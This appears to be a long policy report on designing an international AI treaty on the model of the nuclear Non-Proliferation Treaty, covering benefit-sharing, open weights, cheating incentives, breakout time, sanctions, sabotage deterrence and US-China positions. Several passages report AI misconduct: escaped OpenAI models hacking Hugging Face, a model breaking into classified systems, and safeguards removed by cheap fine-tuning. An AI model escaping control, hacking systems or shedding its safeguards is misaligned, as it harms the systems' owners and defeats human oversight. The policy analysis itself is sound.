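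The non-nuclear states have found no court that will decide whether the nuclear states have met their duty to negotiate disarmament. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Six had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. The court dismissed the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. All three have since narrowed the terms on which they accept its jurisdiction, so another case is unlikely.

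According to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, there were about 12,187 nuclear warheads in the world in January 2026. The total has fallen since the Cold War as Russia and the United States dismantled old weapons, but SIPRI expects it to start rising. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February. In its *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026), made for the Non-Aligned Movement, Uganda called the trend "a clear violation of Article VI" of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

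The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran, but negotiators had already weakened the section on disarmament. The first draft said that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. That principle was gone by the fourth draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers afterwards that they were wrong to expect other states to keep promises if they did not keep their own.

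Non-nuclear states had more leverage before 1995, when they could have renewed the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a fixed period. They made it permanent as part of a package that included further disarmament commitments, which they have since had few ways to enforce. A state considering an AI treaty could reasonably decide not to bind itself permanently if the commitments it receives in return have no deadline.

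### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a bargain for AI named after "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower set out to promote civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would make three commitments:

- **Safety regulation.** Each member would hold frontier AI on its territory to common standards, limited to catastrophic risks.
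- **Benefit-sharing.** The states that gain most from frontier AI would have to fund programmes that spread the benefits, especially to members in the Global South.
- **Non-proliferation.** Members would jointly keep high-risk systems, and the chips needed to build them, away from states outside the agreement.

The commitments depend on one another. Shared benefits compensate members for accepting regulation, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting the members' rules. The United States and its allies could enforce these controls because, by O'Keefe's figures, they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The Secure Chips Agreement relies on the same advantage, but O'Keefe says much more about what poorer countries would get for complying.

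He wants those countries to help design the programme from the start and to choose what suits them, which might be subsidised access to models, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. He admits that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes have fallen short, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

O'Keefe's plan improves on the NPT in one respect, because the leading states would accept safety rules themselves. But their own governments would enforce those rules, and they could build ever more capable systems as long as they met the safety standards. O'Keefe also concedes that governments may find it harder to regulate their own AI projects than those of private companies. His plan therefore answers the complaint about Article IV better than the complaint about Article VI.

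### Benefits that can and cannot be withdrawn

O'Keefe warns that a state might accept chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. He wants benefits that strengthen the recipient but are "robust to their defection". These aims conflict, because a benefit that the supplier can withdraw protects against defection but leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier.

| Benefit | What the state gains | Can the provider withdraw it? |
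|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to frontier models | Use of the best systems without building one | Yes, at once |
| Chips for approved uses | Capacity to run and adapt models at home | Only future deliveries, unless the chips have off-switches |
| Published weights | A model it can keep and alter | No, but the developer can withhold the next one |
| Money | Free choice of what to buy | Only future payments |
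| A vote in the governing body | Influence over the rules | Only by changing or leaving the treaty |
| Limits on the leading states | A smaller gap and less danger | Yes, by breaking or leaving the treaty |

Sharing money avoids much of the conflict, since a government can keep what it has received without holding a dangerous model. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that AI's value may depend on workers, data, natural resources and public research in many countries, so countries other than the one where a company has its headquarters may also have a fair claim on its profits. Royalties, a formula for dividing taxable profits or an internationally governed fund could distribute the money.

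*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) points out that without such an arrangement, the countries that host AI chips can decide how to tax them, while those that rent computing from abroad miss out. The IAEA's unfunded projects suggest that contributions should be compulsory.

Leading states give up little power by granting other states a vote if they keep a veto, as the United States and China would under the MIRI draft. Voluntary promises are worth even less to states without advanced AI. India tried to put development at the centre of the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but many of its priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives, according to Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*.

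### Non-proliferation with rules on use

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, by Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, makes the fullest case for accepting an unequal treaty. Their "NPT+" would confine the most powerful AI to a few states, set norms for how those states use it, and compensate other states with economic help. Those other states might also be able to use the models through an interface, without holding the weights.

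The argument for non-proliferation is mainly about what powerful states will accept. Leading states have a reason to support non-proliferation because it preserves their position. It also requires less intrusive inspection, because tracking goods between countries is easier than watching what happens inside them. Cheating matters less too, because the tenth state to get a weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first.

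Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers gave up biological weapons, but they had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The United States accepted treaty limits on missile defences when the defences barely worked, and left the treaty once they looked viable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that there is "probably no way to avoid a stratified international system". They expect excluded states to protest unless they receive enough compensation, and companies in the leading states to press for permission to sell to them. Leading states may also neglect the regime or ignore violations by their friends. Guaranteed shares of the benefits could persuade some weaker states to drop out of a race, but these states might also need security guarantees.

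This is a strong argument that NPT+ is easier to negotiate than a treaty binding everyone, but it doesn't show that the bargain is fair. It also depends on countries being able to enjoy AI's benefits without receiving the technology or its most dangerous inputs, which Emery-Xu and colleagues say nobody can yet confirm. They think restricting access to chips would be difficult or impossible if ordinary business needs the same ones as advanced AI.

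### Why the peaceful share is hard to separate

A supplier can sell a country a power reactor and its fuel without the means to enrich uranium for a bomb. AI can't be physically divided this way, because the skills that make a model more useful also tend to make it more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at a small drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and within hours found 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

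Removing a model's knowledge of toxic chemistry would make it safer, but also less useful to a poisons unit or a pesticide regulator. A treaty that shared only harmless models would tend to share weak ones, and the gap between those and the leading states' own models would grow as AI improved.

Hosted access offers a partial solution because the provider can refuse individual requests, so it could help a hospital and refuse a weapons maker that uses the same model. But to do this, the provider has to examine what each customer asks. A country would therefore have to let a foreign company see much of its work to get the benefits, while buying reactor fuel requires no comparable disclosure.

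The NPT contains a precedent for this kind of service. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Article V promised non-nuclear states the benefits of such explosions, while the nuclear powers kept control of the devices. The price was to be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs. The idea proved impractical and the service was never used, but negotiators could borrow the pricing rule. An AI treaty might require companies to charge poorer members only for running a model, leaving richer customers to pay for its development.

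### A middle-income state weighs the offer

Suppose a state of 50 million people has a public health service, a modest technology industry and a language that foreign companies have neglected. A treaty would bar it from training a frontier model and instead offer it access to one that someone else hosts.

A state without advanced AI would give up training its own large models, which it could partly afford to do. At $2 per chip per hour, a training run the size of GPT-4's would cost about $28 million, not counting staff and failed experiments. The resulting model would probably be well behind today's frontier. Hosted access would give hospitals and businesses a better model sooner, so the exchange would be a good one for most of the economy.

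Access to a restricted model hosted abroad would be much less useful for a government's own work than for other uses. The tax office and the defence ministry would be unwise to send confidential data to foreign servers. If the central bank wanted to find flaws in its payment software, the provider might block the request because criminals make the same kind. Government agencies in the leading countries could meanwhile use the unrestricted model.

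The provider could also end the service without warning, and the state would lose access to a hosted model immediately. A state whose nuclear fuel supply is cut off has time to negotiate or find another supplier, because a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already in it.

This fear is reasonable, because American policy advisers have openly recommended using access as leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured sorting countries into tiers for chip exports and using chips to "cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) recommended expanding access to AI applications partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". Both aims make sense for the United States, but a state that followed the debate would see that these advisers intended it to depend on American technology.

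The treaty could reduce the risk by guaranteeing service from companies in at least two rival countries, requiring a year's notice before any cut-off and letting an independent panel hear appeals. The provider could run the model on sealed machines in the customer state, which would keep data there but make the weights easier to steal. The state should also insist on keeping a smaller model of its own for secret work. It would have good reason to accept a treaty with these terms. Otherwise, it would be trading a limited ability that it controls for a greater one that another country could switch off.

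### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the obvious candidate for the smaller national model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for them on grounds of fairness. It cites findings that companies operate public cloud computing sites in only 39 countries, 30 of which have AI chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. Most other countries cannot train a frontier model, but they can download a smaller open one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their language and laws.

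Restricting open models may make the world less safe. Gomes expects people who lose legal access to turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and unapproved software, where regulators see less. Everyone else would depend more heavily on a few foreign companies. Cheaper hosted services would not end this dependence, because customers would still rely on the provider's platform and send it their data.

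The argument about dependence is convincing. The evidence that restriction drives use underground is weaker, because it comes from related problems. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Neither measures what people would do if developers stopped publishing the weights of their most capable models. Some users would look for illegal copies, but an unpublished model is much harder to find than a banned website.

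The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. Gomes accepts that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and that poorer countries cannot get the benefit without this danger. He adds that hosted models are vulnerable too. In one experiment, researchers removed the safeguards from an OpenAI model through the company's customisation service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. But a company that discovers such an attack on a hosted model can close the account and repair the service, which a developer cannot do once it has published the weights.

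Gomes proposes moving the controls into the chips, which would record or limit what they run while model weights circulate freely. The meters this requires are not ready, and small models already run on home computers that no such system covers. The country that designed the chips might also gain a new way to control other countries, so poorer states would need a say in how the controls worked.

In fairness to states without advanced AI, a treaty should protect the right to publish models that add little to what criminals can already do. The fairness argument should not extend to a model that could help a small group cause mass deaths, since people in poor countries would be among the victims. Regulators would have to decide which models fall between these cases without tests that can prove a model harmless.

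It might help if developers first offered a model as a hosted service and published the weights later, only if independent testers found no serious danger when they tested it without its safeguards. Open weights would still give countries only limited independence, because a developer that published one model could withhold the next.

### Freezing a lead or halting everyone

How fair a treaty looks depends largely on whether it lets the leading states keep advancing. NPT+ and Chips for Peace would both let them build more powerful AI while restricting others. If the advantages of better AI never level off, unlike those of extra warheads, the gap between the leaders and the rest will widen every year, in medicine and industry as well as in weapons. Compensation can make excluded states richer than they would otherwise be, but it doesn't resolve the complaint that other governments decide what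 they may have. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

A halt to advanced AI development would remove much of the complaint that a treaty favours the states already ahead, because those states would give up the most. In effect, they would fulfil their equivalent of the NPT's disarmament promise on the first day. Miotti and Wasil's compute cap goes furthest because it also covers existing models. Poorer states would need less compensation, since they would lose few projects of their own and be protected from those of other states.

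Some objections to a halt would remain:

- **Existing advantages.** Under the MIRI draft, the leading countries would keep their chips, their expertise and most uses of their existing models.
- **Control.** Other members would have to follow the training rules without a seat on the council that could change them.
- **Lost benefits.** A country with too few doctors may lose more from a delay in medical AI than a country with plenty.
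- **The restart.** If the halt ended, the states with the most chips and trained researchers would begin ahead.

A halt could address the first two objections by widening access to existing models and enlarging the council. The applied research allowed under the MIRI draft would reduce the loss to medicine, and an agreement to share any safe designs that emerged would make the restart fairer. The inequality in a freeze is harder to fix because it is the leading states' reason for signing.

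A state offered a freeze could ask for better terms than the non-nuclear states got. It could promise restraint for five years at a time, and renew only if the leading AI states had met measurable limits on their training runs by set dates and delivered the promised benefits. If they hadn't, its obligations would expire at the end of the term, and it wouldn't have to prove bad faith in court. Short terms would also give every member a regular opportunity to leave, so the leaders would probably demand something in return, such as that the state give up any sensitive chips it had received.

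## What happens when a state cheats or withdraws

A member that dislikes an AI treaty can withdraw before a renewal date, or it can stay in and secretly break the rules while still receiving the benefits. Its choice will depend on what it expects to gain, how likely other states are to notice, and how they would respond.

### When cheating pays

Suppose cheating brings a state a gain of G if nobody detects it and a loss of L if somebody does. If p is the probability of detection, cheating pays on average when

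(1 − p) × G > p × L

which is the same as saying that p is below G ÷ (G + L). If G is 100 and L is 50, cheating pays whenever the chance of detection is below two-thirds. If L is 300, it pays only below a quarter. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for weak inspections, provided the state expects to suffer them. If other governments would impose the penalty of 300 only one time in six, it is worth just 50 as a deterrent, and inspectors would again have to catch two-thirds of cheats.

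The model works for ordinary temptations but gives odd results for superintelligence:

| What the state believes | G | L | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating brings a modest advantage, with a mild penalty | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Cheating brings a modest advantage, with a severe penalty | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Cheating brings an enormous advantage | 10,000 | 300 | 97% |
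| Cheating brings victory, and the winner can ignore any penalty | Any gain | 0 | 100% |
| Superintelligence would kill its own people too | Below zero | Any loss | None |

If a state thinks that winning the AI race would be decisive, no penalty will deter it, because it expects to become too powerful to punish. Other states could only stop the project before it succeeds. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, that no government would build superintelligence if it understood that doing so would be suicide. But they say a leader who saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try.

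Some invented numbers show where such a leader might change course. If success is worth 100 and extinction is a loss of 900, cheating with a 5% risk of extinction has an expected gain of 50. At 10% the expected gain is zero, and above that the leader shouldn't cheat even with no chance of being caught. But this assumes that nobody else is building superintelligence. A leader who expects a rival to build it anyway can't keep the country safe by holding back, so fear of superintelligence helps a treaty only if each side also trusts that the other has stopped.

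### Breakout time

Catching a cheat is useless if it happens too late. Breakout is a rush from apparent compliance to the forbidden capability, and an agreement can prevent it only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

In the nuclear case, breakout time usually means the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. American officials put it at about a year for Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium. By 2024, six years after the United States left the deal, their estimate was one or two weeks. Turning the uranium into a working weapon would take longer.

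An AI developer could break some limits much faster. At 40% utilisation, a thousand H100 chips could reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling in about a month, and a million could reach it in under an hour. A thief could copy a finished model in minutes.

Scher and colleagues would give an accused state five days to explain itself, half the maximum the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but they say even this may be too long. Once the Executive Council called for an inspection, the state would have another 24 hours to let inspectors in. About 4,800 H100 chips could complete a forbidden training run in those six days.

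Crossing the ceiling breaches the treaty but wouldn't by itself produce a superintelligence, since existing models such as DeepSeek-R1 have already passed it. Nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections put it at months to years once AI systems take over AI research entirely. They are replying to David Abecassis, one of the MIRI draft's main authors, who thinks it could take days or weeks.

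Governments could give themselves more time to respond to cheating by destroying AI chips and closing the factories that make them. The MIRI draft estimates that a state that cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. The draft instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it relies on monitoring and a quick response.

### How the NPT has dealt with violators

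**Iraq** belonged to the NPT while it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s. IAEA inspectors concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared and missed the others, which were discovered only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. A UN commission then oversaw the destruction of its banned weapons. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed the inspectors.

Governments overlooked Iraq's earlier nuclear programme. The IAEA tried to correct that failure with a stronger model agreement, approved in 1997, that lets inspectors look for undeclared material. In 2003 the United States led an invasion over weapons that Iraq no longer had, although IAEA inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

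North Korea shows the limits of detection. Intelligence from other states led the IAEA to demand a special inspection over undeclared plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea already had a bomb to bargain over, and its leaders evidently valued it more than they feared the penalty. Perry World House (2026) finds that the country shows no interest in slowing its work on missiles and other ways to deliver nuclear weapons.

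**Iran** has stayed in the NPT. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared it in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

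The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was then known to be operating, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. But because of them, inspectors also lost track of the uranium stockpile. War broke out again on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Despite a deal on access earlier in the year, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the quarter before the IAEA's November board meeting.

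The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that this reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to the state broadcaster Press TV. Each side has a point. The IAEA's director says there is no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return, so Iran is choosing to keep them out, but the bombing prevented a visit they had scheduled to Isfahan. The bombing also set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium and left outsiders knowing less about what remained.

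### Non-members and states that disarmed

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their tests in 1998 but lifted most within a few years. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule against supplying states that lack full safeguards. Staying outside the treaty turned out to have much milder consequences than joining and cheating. Such holdouts would be a bigger problem for an AI treaty if one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone.

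More states have given up nuclear weapons or weapons programmes than have kept them. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining the NPT in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia by 1996. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and Argentina abandoned weapons work or research that could have led to a bomb. These cases make the record much better than a list of violators suggests, and most of them involved no force.

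A government asked to surrender its AI chips will remember what later happened to Ukraine and Libya. Ukraine received security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain in 1994, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was overthrown and killed in 2011 after a NATO bombing campaign.

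### The strain on arms control in 2026

A treaty between the United States and China would have to restrain equals, so the agreements between Washington and Moscow are a better guide to enforcement than the NPT. The United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, saying that Russia had violated it, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits either. The main remedy for a violation was to leave the treaty, which in the case of an AI treaty would restart the AI race.

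New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House blames this on Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. It doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can work for three leading nuclear powers. France plans a larger arsenal, and the United States is expanding its missile defences.

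The NPT's review conference failed to reach consensus in May because of a dispute over references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States apparently insisted on, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). The treaty remains in force, but its members could not agree on an eight-page text about it. An AI treaty would need many of the same governments to agree, within days, that one of them had cheated.

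### Sanctions and the Security Council

Trade penalties are the mildest way to enforce an AI treaty. Under MIRI's plan, members would deny advanced chips and chipmaking machines to states that refuse to join, and would ban imports of those states' AI services. States that joined could use members' computing clusters for approved work, and richer members would help pay for monitoring. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all took part, a state outside the treaty would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art chips. Its existing chips would gradually fail or become obsolete.

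Chip sanctions work slowly, however. A country with a large stock of chips could train models for years before shortages stopped it, while a forbidden training run might take weeks. Sanctions are therefore better at keeping a state from acquiring the means to cheat than at punishing one that already has them. Sanctions on the United States or China would also hurt the countries imposing them.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Perry World House's 2025 collection, suggest putting pressure on companies. Leading states and firms would form a "cartel" with common standards, and firms outside it would risk losing lucrative government and commercial markets. This would quickly hurt a company that depends on foreign customers. But the cartel would be designed to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, and it would not stop a state from funding its own secret project.

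Members could also refer a violator to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. The Council was able to act against North Korea and Iran because neither has a veto. The United States and China, the states best able to break an AI treaty, could veto sanctions or force against themselves.

The 2015 Iran deal prevented Iran's allies from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the earlier sanctions would return after thirty days unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could use a similar rule for chip deliveries, which would stop automatically unless members voted to continue them, though exporting states would still have to comply.

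### Force in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues begin with peaceful remedies. If their Executive Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, require a state to surrender AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the United States and China must both agree to the council's decisions. Either could therefore block a finding against itself, or even an inspection on its own territory, so these remedies would work only against other countries.

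Under Article XII of the draft, any member with credible evidence that a state or other group is trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" without the council's prior consent, even if the target had not joined the treaty. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They are meant as a last resort after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, but a member could skip those steps in an emergency.

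The draft tries to keep such attacks limited:

- The attacker must use no more force than necessary, minimise harm to civilians where practical, and stop when the threat has ended.
- It may not annex territory or use the danger as a pretext for changing a government.
- It must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop.
- Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets the rules, and the council reviews it afterwards.

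Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is safer to make the conditions for doing so explicit. This has some merit, since a government that knows what will provoke an attack can avoid provoking one. But the attacker would be the first to judge the evidence, and the United States or China could block any censure of its own strike.

The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop a possible weapons programme, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. A training run is at least as far from an armed attack as a reactor is. Members could agree among themselves to accept the risk of being attacked, but a state that never joined would not have accepted it.

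False alarms would be common if violations were rare. Suppose one suspicious site in a hundred hides a forbidden project, and a test gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not a site hides one. Out of 10,000 sites, the test would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one alarm in six would be genuine. An alarm would be reliable enough to justify an inspection, but far short of what an air strike would require.

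Withdrawal would be much harder than under the NPT, which requires only three months' notice. A state leaving the MIRI agreement would have to give a year's notice and use that time to send its large chip clusters abroad or destroy them. Other states could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. On paper, these rules would prevent a state from doing what North Korea did when it left the NPT and then tested nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to race to superintelligence probably wouldn't give up its chips first, but its refusal would clearly warn other states of its plans.

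The draft mentions stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. A reliable switch would be far safer than a missile strike, but it would also let a rival, or a hacker who stole its codes, disable systems that hospitals and businesses use.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

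Under the 2025 plan for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the major powers would threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. The attacks would escalate from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks, and then to strikes on data centres. The main red line would be AI research conducted entirely by AI systems. Governments could start without a treaty, although more stable versions of the plan would include inspections.

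The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still strike back. But under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison also shows MAIM's weakness, because the attacks on Iran have neither ended the programme nor produced a settlement.

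MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A delay is a weak deterrent when the prize is as large as world domination.

It is also hard to tell when a state has crossed the red line, because laboratories hand work to AI systems gradually and no single step clearly justifies an attack. A government could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but it would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that such a standoff is stable only if each side can observe and disrupt the other's work.

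Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can survive some vagueness. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Small acts of sabotage could also serve as warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a race to superintelligence would tempt governments to attack each other whether or not anyone adopted MAIM.

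They are probably right about the temptation. But a public threat can make it harder for a leader to back down, and blacking out a power grid is much more visible than letting an AI system design part of its successor.

MAIM also conflicts with the need to protect dangerous models. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But a foreign intelligence service that can sabotage a laboratory can often steal from it too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if laboratories became secure against cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat would rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

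### War between nuclear powers

All the plans that rely on force risk nuclear retaliation. Iran could not answer the strikes on its territory with nuclear weapons, but the United States, China and Russia could. If Fearon is right that they would remain vulnerable to each other's arsenals even with advanced AI, a country that lost its data centres could still retaliate. Karl Mueller adds in the same Perry World House collection that beliefs may matter more than facts, since a government could attack because it wrongly feared that a rival was about to make its nuclear weapons useless.

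Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of necessary targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he recalls warning, with two colleagues, of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcing a ban could lead to war, and consider the risk justified if the alternative is extinction. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres is believable only if the leaders making it fear superintelligence more than nuclear retaliation. If the other state's leaders share that fear, neither side wants to build superintelligence and the threat is hardly needed. The threat matters most when they don't share it, which is also when it is most likely to end in war.

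Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather better intelligence, keep pace with the other and protect its infrastructure so that no sudden advance or attack could cripple it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and through many small steps. It would reduce the risk of war but would not enforce a ban, and it offers little protection if one project suddenly pulls far ahead or loses control of its system.

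MIRI's suggestion of earlier red lines is more useful for a treaty that bans superintelligence. Governments would respond to undeclared chip factories or large collections of chips before anyone had used them to train a dangerous model. This would delay some of AI's benefits and could still lead to a confrontation. But a large data centre takes many months to build, so governments that discovered one early would have time for inspections, negotiations and sanctions before they had to consider an attack.

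## Whether the United States, China and other governments would agree

Before the United States and China signed a treaty forbidding certain data centres, their leaders would probably have to believe that advanced AI endangers both countries, that both would do better by holding back than by racing, and that negotiators could finish in time. The two governments' statements about AI in the autumn of 2026, along with their actions, give some idea of how close they are to believing any of this.

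### September at the United Nations

On 21 September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on July's incident, in which escaped OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reported that the panel warned of a small but real possibility of irreversible catastrophic harm. The panel also described current safeguards as "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

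Governments can easily disagree about how to respond to a small risk. A government that thinks any avoidable risk of irreversible catastrophe is too high will want limits now, while one that mainly fears falling behind may accept the risk. The incident made loss of control easier to imagine, but hacking a company does far less harm than destroying a city.

On the same day, 22 leaders and ministers issued a joint appeal. The list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) covers 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. They made three requests:

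- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, including compulsory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN members** should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

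The proposed institution resembles an IAEA for AI, but the signatories promised only to explore it. They didn't ask for a pause, a limit on compute or a ban. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council had signed by 21 September. The Netherlands was the only signatory among the five chipmaking countries that Belfield's plan depends on.

President Trump answered the next day, telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who warn about AI with those who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. Borenstein points out that the UN climate report Trump was referring to made no such prediction.

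On 23 September the Security Council heard from company heads as well as diplomats. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) carries the Associated Press account of what they said:

| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | People could lose control of the future to AI, so governments need to set safeguards |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Governments should agree not to let AI build biological weapons, work out how to verify what models can do, and set common standards for testing |
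| Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Worries about control don't justify a pause or new global governance |
| Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador | Every country should be free to choose its AI technology without having to take sides |
| Ed Miliband, British foreign secretary | The world can't leave it to companies to prevent disaster |
| Jean-Noël Barrot, French foreign minister | Governments must regulate AI now, as they had to regulate the atom |

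Only Kratsios rejected new international controls outright, but he represented the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers and a veto in the UN Security Council.

### The American case against a treaty

Fear of losing the lead in AI explains part of the American position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the AI diplomacy with China, says American laboratories have to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump gave the same reason in September for his reluctance to add guardrails.

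The other fear is that an international agency could give rivals a say over American companies, and perhaps a look at their models. One reasonable argument behind this fear is that, if inspections are weak, a treaty restrains a country with courts, journalists and whistleblowers more than one whose government can silence all three. But a lead in AI does not protect against an accident in an American laboratory, and it was an American company's models that hacked Hugging Face.

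The US administration also treats frontier AI as a security risk. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) writes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April because of its skill at cyberattacks. He quotes the head of the National Security Agency as confirming that the model broke into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours. By his account, the administration then set up voluntary reviews of models before release. It later used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and a scaled-back version, Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both.

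That is non-proliferation by one country acting alone. The American government evidently sees much more danger in others having the most capable models than in American companies building them. A treaty like the NPT would suit this view quite well if it let the United States keep building such models, but a halt for everyone would not.

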